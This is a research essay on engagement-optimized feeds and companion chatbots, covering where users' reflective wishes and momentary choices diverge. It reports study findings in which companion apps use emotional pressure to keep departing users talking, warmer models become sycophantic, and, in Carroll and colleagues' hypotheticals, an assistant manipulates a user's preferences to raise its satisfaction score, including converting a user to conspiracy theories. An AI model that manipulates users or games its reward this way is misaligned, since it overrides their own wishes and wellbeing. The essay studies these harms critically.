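Suppose engineers start with the content in the first row and make it steadily more moreish. They see sessions lengthen from 10 items to 20, but the user's benefit falls to zero. If they go any further, she stops visiting, so her use drops from 20 items to zero. This is another explanation for quitting "cold turkey", and it doesn't require Becker and Murphy's stock of past use. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility.

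The users in the last two rows both average 20 items per session, but one gains nothing and the other gains 20, so average session length can't distinguish them. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plugin to reorder the feed would face the same problem if the plugin learned only from the user's activity.

A platform can also distinguish the two rows in this example by how much session lengths vary around the average, but this doesn't work in general because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. With v = 3 and W = 1, content with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives sessions averaging 14 items and a utility of 16. Swapping the values to q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 gives the same distribution of session lengths but lowers the utility to 1.

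A viewer can spend more time on content that gives her less utility, even when nothing is moreish. Suppose p is 0 and W is 1, and she can learn a repair from a concise series of videos (v = 2, q = 0.9) or a padded one (v = 1.2, q = 0.95). She watches 20 videos of the padded series, compared with 10 of the concise one, but her utility is 4 instead of 10.

Moreishness is not always bad, since more tempting content may also be better. Suppose that q is 0.9, W is 1 and v rises with moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p. The user is best off when p is about 0.68, which gives her sessions of about 12 items and a utility of 14.7. Up to that point, engineers who lengthen her sessions are helping her. If they continue until sessions reach their maximum of nearly 30 items, her utility falls to zero.

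### What the model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. That assumption is close to the view that favors the reflective wish, so their model can't be evidence for that view. Someone who also counted system 1's enjoyment would not score every extra item as a loss.

In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go, so no user's visits leave her worse off on average. A trapped user is one who stays too long and gains little. The model can explain why the app user stays for forty minutes, but not why she opens the app at 11:30 after asking it to keep her out. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss one exception, in which people see a post embedded on another site before system 2 can refuse. A notification at 11:25 might work similarly.

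The model also assumes that use doesn't change the user. A drug can cause tolerance, which would lower v, and heavy use can damage the rest of a person's life, which would lower W. The second change would make the platform look better than it is. If W fell from 1 to 0.5 in the original example, the user would accept sessions of up to 40 items before quitting, because her life away from the platform would offer her less. Kleinberg and colleagues say moreishness does not capture everything about addiction and suggest adding habit formation to the model.

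### Evidence from outside the session

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other signals. Suppose users honestly rate each session when it ends. With the content that stays interesting longer (q = 0.95, p = 0), a 60-item session is worth 60. With the content that is as moreish as the user will accept (q = 0.9, p = 10/11), a one-item session is worth 1, but a 60-item session is worth about −5 on average. In general, once sessions are long enough, ratings rise with length if q is greater than p and fall if p is greater than q. A platform would need only enough ratings to see whether they rise or fall as sessions get longer.

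A platform can also count the people who leave. Suppose half of the users have better things to do, with W = 1.5 instead of 1. With v = 2 and q = 0.9, these users quit once p passes about 0.77, when sessions average just over 13 items. An engineer who looks only at active users would see sessions keep getting longer, but the average across everyone, including those who quit, drops to under 7 items and never rises above 10 again.

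Design changes can also reveal moreishness. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many people leave at that point, temptation was probably keeping them there. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these conclusions depend on the designer's beliefs about what a break or autoplay does, and that data alone can't supply those beliefs, which is the same difficulty as in Armstrong and Mindermann's smoker example.

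### How far ahead a user has to plan

Instead of quitting, a user could try to teach the algorithm by refusing recommendations she doesn't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead she would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximizes engagement and infers from her responses what kind of user she is.

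One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The songs keep her listening longer, so if she always accepts them, the algorithm will keep recommending them. To change its recommendations, she has to turn down songs she would have got some enjoyment from.

Suppose a calm track is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Suppose also that so many other listeners prefer the singer that the algorithm will offer her his songs until she refuses one. If she accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets 0 now and 10 every time after that. She discounts each later recommendation by a factor γ, so refusing is better if 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to be longer than

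r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) that of the tempting one. The woman has to look more than 10/2 = 5 recommendations ahead. A user who doesn't plan far enough ahead accepts the tempting item every time. If the singer's songs were worth 5 to her, looking 2 recommendations ahead would be enough, but if they were worth 9, she would need to look 10 ahead. Content that is almost as good as what she wants is therefore the hardest to get rid of, although she also loses less by keeping it.

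Shirali then adds a button that brings the user no direct benefit and takes a little effort to press. The model assumes that people who prefer the singer never press it, so the algorithm can infer from a press that she is not one of them. She no longer has to refuse his songs outright to show this, but she does have to accept them rarely enough that calm music would get more listening time. If she listens to his songs for twice as long as calm music when she accepts them, she has to accept them just under half the time.

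If pressing the button costs her 1, the first step now brings her about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. In general it is

(r(b) − (k × r(a) − c))/(r(b) − r(a))

where c is the cost of pressing and k is how long the better item holds her, as a fraction of how long the tempting one does. The formula also shows where a button helps least. If the singer's songs held her for ten times as long as calm music, then even a button that cost only 0.5 would reduce the horizon from 5 to just 4.85.

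Like the smokers' deposit, but on a much smaller scale, the button is informative only if people who don't share the wish won't bother to press it. This is a mathematical result that Shirali did not test on users. The model assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. It also assumes that system 2 can refuse a recommendation, which the app user may find difficult at 11:30.

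### Recommending what people would ideally read

A more direct approach is to ask people what they would like to want. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" and how much they "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles. The researchers then trained models on the answers to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's responses to the other 42.

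A new group of 6,488 people then rated how likely they were to read each of the 42 articles now or save it for later. Each person received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles, either their predicted actual favorite, their predicted ideal favorite or a random one. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal favorites differed. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who would have declined it.

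| Response | Actual favorite | Ideal favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A system that measured clicks or enjoyment would favor recommendations based on people's actual preferences over those based on their ideal preferences. Yet people felt better off with the ideal recommendations, which they had enjoyed less. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

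Khambatta and colleagues registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten held. The exception was that people who received their actual favorite were no more likely to say they would read similar articles in the future.

The study covers one article per person and didn't follow what people did later. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary feed. Some people may have said the finance tips made them better off because that seemed the proper answer. The models learned from people's stated intentions to read or save an article, so the study doesn't show that a platform could infer ideal preferences from clicks and watch time.

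### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared users' stated preferences with the output of Twitter's ranking algorithm. In April 2023, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated every tweet on whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

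Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement than when they appeared in order of posting. So the ranking increased use but did little to give people more of what they said they wanted, and for politics it gave them less. These results don't show that engagement is worthless as a signal, since users rated the algorithm's tweets no worse than the recent ones overall.

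Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but they were less partisan almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. They showed less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the other side as before. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore also cater to prejudices they hold on reflection. However, a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

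The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study looked at their feeds at only one point in time. People may also misjudge their own tastes. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against simply replacing behavioral data with stated preferences, because people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why. It recommends combining self-reports with behavior and other evidence, such as how quickly someone interacts with an item.

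### Learning from return visits

Surveys are expensive and most people skip them, so some researchers have looked for a better signal in behavior itself. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits. They assume that a useful session makes someone more likely to come back for a long time, while the effect of a merely moreish session soon wears off. In their model, each past session adds

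a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

to the rate at which the user returns, where t is the time since that session. The session's moreishness determines a₁ and its usefulness determines a₂. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and β₁ is the larger.

Most of the simulations set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. Suppose time is measured in days and a session is equally moreish and useful (a₁ = a₂). Right after the session, moreishness contributes four times as much as usefulness to the chance of a return. After about 11 hours they contribute equally, and after two days usefulness contributes about 100 times as much. The timing of visits therefore provides information that session length does not.

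Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data a platform could recover both quantities and then rank items by usefulness alone. The proof requires that what the platform shows a user doesn't depend on when she visited before, which may not hold for a feed that keeps adapting to her. They tested the method only on simulated users whose behavior followed the model, and for these users it produced much more utility than ranking by engagement.

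Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behavior, in which a person's returns may have little to do with how earlier visits went. This is a serious gap when trying to tell whether someone is trapped. If the app user has come back every night for two years out of habit, the model will attribute those visits to usefulness. The phone study by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habit can last for weeks, whereas the model assumes that only usefulness has lasting effects. A student may also return to TikTok every day because her friends are there, even though she would rather nobody used it.

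Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that, in platforms' experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more over the long run than users with chronological ones. Either engagement ranking serves people better than its critics believe, or people return for reasons other than benefit, and data on returns can't show which is true.

### Surveys inside the ranking system

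Meta has begun to use survey answers to rank videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Few people see the question, so engineers trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. Its inputs include the main system's predictions of engagement.

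When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3 percent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

These results suggest that a platform can sometimes increase satisfaction and use together, as in the model's case where v rises with moreishness. But the predicted answer is only one input to the ranking, and Meta also judges the change by whether people come back. The question is about the video's subject and style, not whether the person wanted to be watching videos. If the app user loves pottery, she could truthfully give a pottery video the top rating at ten past midnight and still wish she had gone to bed.

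Another survey comes even closer to measuring behavior. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025), asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. It compared 63,708 answers from 18 countries with answers to the interest question and to a third question, "Was this video worth your time?" The question about returning predicted whether someone would come back the next day better than the other two questions and better than engagement signals. Ranking posts with a model that predicts answers to this question increased both engagement and return visits.

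The answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with those about whether a video was worth the time. (Bakhshi and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75 for this figure, which doesn't contain 0.63, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.) The two questions overlap, but a trapped user would answer them differently. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would say that he is very likely to return, because he knows that he always does, and a system trained on his answer would show him more of the same. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts return visits will tend to pick a question about what people expect to do rather than one about what they are glad to have done.

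Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it would help more to ask people how much time they want to spend on the platform. A designer could then compare their answers with the time they do spend. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), where p is moreishness. Moreishness is therefore 10/11 for a user who wants 10 items and watches 20, and zero for one who wants 20 and watches 20. This distinguishes the two users even though their average sessions were equally long. Kleinberg and colleagues advise against simply minimizing the difference, however, because it is also zero for someone who has given up on the platform.

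## Companion AI: attachment that grows while enjoyment falls

Companion AIs are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Unlike a feed, a companion AI lets a user say that she is enjoying herself but should be asleep, and it can reply. This should make it easier for the AI to learn what she wants, but it also gives the AI more ways to change what she wants. The largest trial of such chatbots so far suggests that people can become more attached to an AI as they enjoy it less.

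### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one language model. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, including joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. Adding this direction while the model wrote made it warmer, and subtracting it made it more formal.

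Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about personal and emotional topics and half about politics. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100.

In the first conversation, participants found the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful.

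Every Friday, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." These ratings, a measure of separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and the gap between the warmest and coldest versions widened by about 1.2 points a week. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was steeper with warmer versions.

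A month with a warm version of the AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, and the estimates make an average effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the moderately warm version.

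### Sadder to leave, but liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether each participant's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0 percent of participants whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. But a tiny drop in liking counts the same as a large one, and some people would show this combination by chance. Distress rose for 68.2 percent of participants and liking fell for 41.1 percent, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28 percent would show both. The actual figure is lower because liking and distress tended to rise or fall together.

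The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues found about one extra case of the dependency pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Their figures imply that about 25 percent of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21 percent of those with a cold one. When the warm versions discussed emotional topics and the cold versions discussed politics, there was one extra case for every 11 people, and the implied shares were about 27 and 18 percent. Warmth therefore increased the risk, but most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

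### Is sadness a form of "wanting"?

Kirk and colleagues interpret rising distress and falling enjoyment as "wanting" separating from "liking", the split that incentive sensitization theory describes in addiction. But people can be unaware of this kind of "wanting". The cocaine users who pressed one button more often than the other while calling both worthless would probably not have said they were sad to lose it. Someone can also be sad that a vacation is over without feeling any urge to book another. And because participants were paid to talk to the AI on a fixed schedule, the trial couldn't show whether they would have chosen to open it more and more often.

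Much of the rise in distress came in the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants were facing a weekend without the chatbot, but on the fourth they were about to lose it for good. People can be sad to lose something permanently even if they had grown tired of it, as on the last day of a job.

Other measures give the interpretation some support. People who had used a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, by about 6 points out of 100, though a separate trial found no such effect a month after a single session. At the end of the main trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time and earned them nothing. Still, 44 percent did it, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately. But overall, people with warm versions were no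 more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

Sadness at parting is also normal in healthy relationships, where early excitement often fades as attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening relationship normally brings mutual understanding and other benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood over time and no healthier. This is reasonable, but people still felt better understood by the warm versions on average, and twenty short conversations may be too few to improve anyone's health. The participants also came from the general population, and people who seek out a companion because they are isolated might benefit more or become more dependent.

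The trial is therefore good evidence that a warm chatbot can increase attachment without improving people's health over a month, but much weaker evidence that this attachment is a craving.

### Why first impressions favor warmth

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations. Someone who rates a first conversation judges the chatbot's jokes and confidences while they are new, without knowing how they would come across in the twentieth.

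Suppose a company is choosing between a warm chatbot and a plain one that gives better answers, and that better answers add 6 points to a rating in every conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth added 11 points in the first conversation but only 4 in the twentieth. The warm chatbot would therefore be rated 5 points higher than the plain one in the first conversation and 2 points lower in the twentieth. If the company only collects ratings of first conversations, it will choose the warm chatbot no matter how many people it asks. In the actual trial, the warm versions were still rated slightly higher at the end, so the first ratings exaggerated people's later preference but did not reverse it.

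Warmth can also bring other traits with it. When Kirk and colleagues made the model warmer, it became much more sycophantic.

A company could ask long-term users instead, but this would leave out everyone who had quit. Those who remained might also give high ratings partly because they had become attached.

### What other studies found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more emotionally expressive one. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with the expressive voice ended up less emotionally dependent than those who typed. But people with the expressive voice chose to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared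 with 4.4 for typing), and a comparison at equal times leaves out any dependence that results from the extra use. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that warmth increases attachment.

Conversations on personal topics also led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones, but slightly more loneliness. The heaviest users became lonelier and more dependent and socialized less, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

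Returning to a chatbot without being paid is better evidence of "wanting" than sadness is. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. The participants had not sought out a companion, but the result counts against the idea that companion chatbots quickly hook whoever tries them.

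The benefits for loneliness may also be brief. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments in which companion chatbots reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week trial of 296 new university students, published in 2026. The students texted a randomly chosen student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

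Studies of existing users show what happens when people choose their own companion, but make it harder to tell what the companion caused. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The heaviest users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and later used the app more for companionship and confided in it more. Continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mostly because these users spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others before turning to the app. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using the app without any help, and people who had used it mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else.

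Part of the bond may come from the users themselves. Hwang, Li and colleagues (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they were starting to see it much as they saw their own companions. This might help explain why so many people became attached even to a cold chatbot.

### Staying after saying goodbye

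A companion app can also keep people talking when they don't want to stay and aren't enjoying it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first had simulated users say goodbye 1,200 times on six apps. On five of them, 37 percent of the replies used emotional pressure, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or describing grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used emotional pressure, so companion AI can work without it.

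In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When it wished them well, they stayed an average of 16 more seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, those averages were 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity helped explain the effect of this reply, and that anger helped explain why people sent more messages across all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75 percent of the people said again that they wanted to leave.

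These people said they were leaving and then stayed a little longer. Someone who trusts only choices could say they preferred to stay, but that conflicts with what they said they wanted. Feeds rarely provide such direct evidence of a conflict between wish and choice. Training a companion only to increase engagement would still reward the extra 82 seconds, even though these tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app.

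### When the user endorses the attachment

A companion can also dispute the user's wish. If the app user says at 11:30 that she meant to be asleep by now, her companion could remind her of what she asked for at noon, or tell her that she is too hard on herself and that these talks are the best part of her day. The second answer is not always manipulation. Emily, the unhappy chemistry student, needed someone to question her plan to stay in graduate school. But training a companion to keep people talking rewards it for making this argument whether or not it is true.

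Using a companion AI for months may partly shape what a person says she wants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who spent a month with a warm version saw their AI as more of a friend, by 14 points on a scale from tool to friend, and were slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. They also wanted more AI companionship in the future. A useful test is to ask whether she would still want the companion after learning that using it may have influenced her wish, but the companion shouldn't be the one to explain this to her.

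Many users endorse their attachment. In the interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults with AI partners thought the relationship was good for them. One woman said her companion's reminders helped her take her medication more regularly. A man said his companion had helped him manage stress so well that he stopped taking medication and left therapy. He may be better off, but his approval is weak evidence of that if he no longer sees anyone who might notice a relapse.

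Like Frankfurt's willing addict, these people approve of the desire they act on, though nothing shows that they are addicted. A designer who wanted to weaken their attachment for their own good would need evidence, beyond heavy use and sadness at parting, that it was harming them.

### Losing a companion

The hardest case is when a company changes or withdraws a companion that people love. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events since 2023, including the closure of the companion app Soulmate and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure, and some users found even this safety measure very distressing.

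For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues analyzed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from communities devoted to the products. Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when people lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or a form of intimacy. The researchers identified distress from word patterns, and upset users may have posted more than others, so the results don't show how many users suffered.

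When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o. Other users were angry about disrupted work or having no choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked for the option to use GPT-4o again. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users but later announced that it would end developers' access in February 2026.

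Many of these users had chosen GPT-4o repeatedly and still wanted to keep it after they had time to think, so their choices matched their reflective wishes. A critic could answer that the model had helped to produce those wishes. An April 2025 update made it so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update within days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. But people also defend their friends because of how those friends have treated them, and that alone doesn't show that the friendship is bad for them.

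Grief over losing an AI companion doesn't show whether the attachment was an addiction, because people suffer both when they lose a friend and when they run out of cigarettes. How they feel later would be more informative. Ex-smokers usually say they are happier, while a widow may miss her husband for the rest of her life and never be glad he is gone. The Reddit study followed each community for only two weeks after a change, which is too short to tell which of these cases the loss of a companion resembles.

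Even a company that believes its AI companion is harming people has to consider the distress that removing it will cause. Part of this distress may be avoidable. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, especially among those most attached. When Soulmate closed, its users got about a week's notice but no other help. Many described the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Inflection, by contrast, let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations.

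Ending a companion gradually, with notice, would suit a user who has already asked to talk to it less. It would also soften the loss for a user who wants to keep her companion, but the company would still be overriding her wish, and would need better evidence of harm than her grief to justify doing so.

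## What an AI should do when the wish and the choice conflict

The app user's problem is smaller than retiring a companion that people love, but it is more common and comes up every night. Suppose an AI assistant on her phone controls access to the app. At noon she tells it to keep her off after 11 p.m., and at 11:30 she tells it to let her in. The assistant could follow her latest request, hold her to the earlier one, ask which she means, or make her wait ten minutes. It could also enforce a lock that she set herself and can undo only with a day's notice.

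### Five ways to respond

Obeying the latest request fits the choice view best, since she now has both options in front of her. It also lets her respond to anything that has come up since noon without explaining herself. But an assistant that always obeys the latest request can't help anyone keep a resolution, because the request to break it always comes after the request to keep it.

Someone who gives priority to the reflective wish would usually hold her to the noon request, and Bernheim and Rangel might agree if a lit screen triggered the later one. On the reflective view, the noon request has authority because she thought it over, not because it came first. If she had asked for unlimited access at noon because a friend was teasing her about her bedtime, and had then thought it over and asked for a lock at 11:30, this view would favor the lock. On the wellbeing view, the assistant should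 keep her out of the feed on nights when sleep would do her more good, but it can rarely know which nights those are.

Asking her fits the idea that an AI should behave as a good assistant would, and it suits anyone who doubts that she has one settled preference. The wording matters, because if the assistant asks only whether she wants to continue, she just has to repeat her choice. Mentioning that she has been sleeping badly and asking whether something has come up would remind her of her own reason for wanting to stop and give her a chance to mention a sick parent. But she already taps past a reminder, and she may soon do the same with a nightly question. The assistant might learn more by asking her at breakfast what it should do next time.

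A ten-minute delay doesn't depend on her answer. If a cue set off the urge, the urge may fade during the wait, and if she has a good reason to be on the app, she can still use it ten minutes later. Ainslie's account supports a delay as a compromise between her competing interests. Bernheim and Rangel would favor it because it hinders sudden use more than planned use.

The lock has the broadest support. Gul and Pesendorfer would count setting it as a choice like any other, and the lock carries out her reflective wish. It serves her wellbeing if she sleeps better. Someone who sees her as a series of competing interests could accept it too, provided she can change the terms for the next night even at 11:30. The phone study found that many people use such a tool when it is offered. But the lock has to let urgent messages through.

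### What each mistake costs

If she has set no lock, the assistant has to act on two conflicting requests. Let c be the chance that the noon request is what she wants overall. Suppose that letting her in costs 1 if it is. Keeping her out costs 3 if it isn't, because she may miss something important and will resent the assistant for overruling her. The right response costs nothing. The expected costs are then

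letting her in = c

keeping her out = 3(1 − c)

Keeping her out does less expected harm only if c, the assistant's probability that she really wants to stay off, is above 0.75. If c is two-thirds, the assistant should still let her in.

Now suppose there is also a delay that makes her worse off by 0.2 whatever she wants, and that by the end of it she makes the right choice for herself. The delay is better than letting her in if c is above 0.2, and better than keeping her out if c is below about 0.93.

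| Chance c that noon is right | Let her in | Keep her out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the assumption that after the delay she chooses what she really wants. Suppose instead that on half of the nights when she really wants to stay off, she waits ten minutes and goes in anyway. The expected loss from the delay is then 0.2 + 0.5c, and the delay is the best response only if c is between 0.4 and 0.8. If she goes in on more than about 73 percent of those nights, the delay is never the best response. She might also learn to open the app at 11:20 so that it is ready by 11:30.

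The harm of wrongly keeping her out matters too. If she is waiting for news from a hospital, that harm might be 20 instead of 3, and the assistant should let her in unless c is above about 0.95. If the assistant always lets messages through, the harm might fall to 1, and keeping her out would make sense once c passes 0.5. A designer can therefore justify a firmer response by making its mistakes less harmful. A company that profits from late sessions has a reason to exaggerate the harm of keeping her out.

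The four views also disagree about c. Someone who trusts choices would set c low if she had only made a passing remark, and higher if she had paid for a lock. Someone who thinks she has no single preference would say that c measures nothing, and could only be the weight a designer has decided to give her noon request.

### When the system can change what she wants

The calculation treats her wish as fixed, but a system that deals with her every day can change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example much like hers. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

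Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, and the same event can get different scores from different states of mind. A designer might score each step by the person's state of mind at that step:

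total = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time do roughly this. In their example of what can go wrong, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

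They also prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and a change that the person can't reverse. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a system that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait.

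Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgment the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Hers as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still change her in unwanted ways |
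| Hers at each moment, if the AI leaves that development unchanged | The AI may be unable to do much at all |
| Hers at the next moment only | The AI is less capable and may still manipulate her |
| That of one state of mind the designer selects | The designer has to justify the selection |
| Every state of mind she could reach, if each prefers the AI's conduct to its doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only conduct that qualifies |

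The third row gives a reason not to always obey the noon request. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

### Which self may consent to the change?

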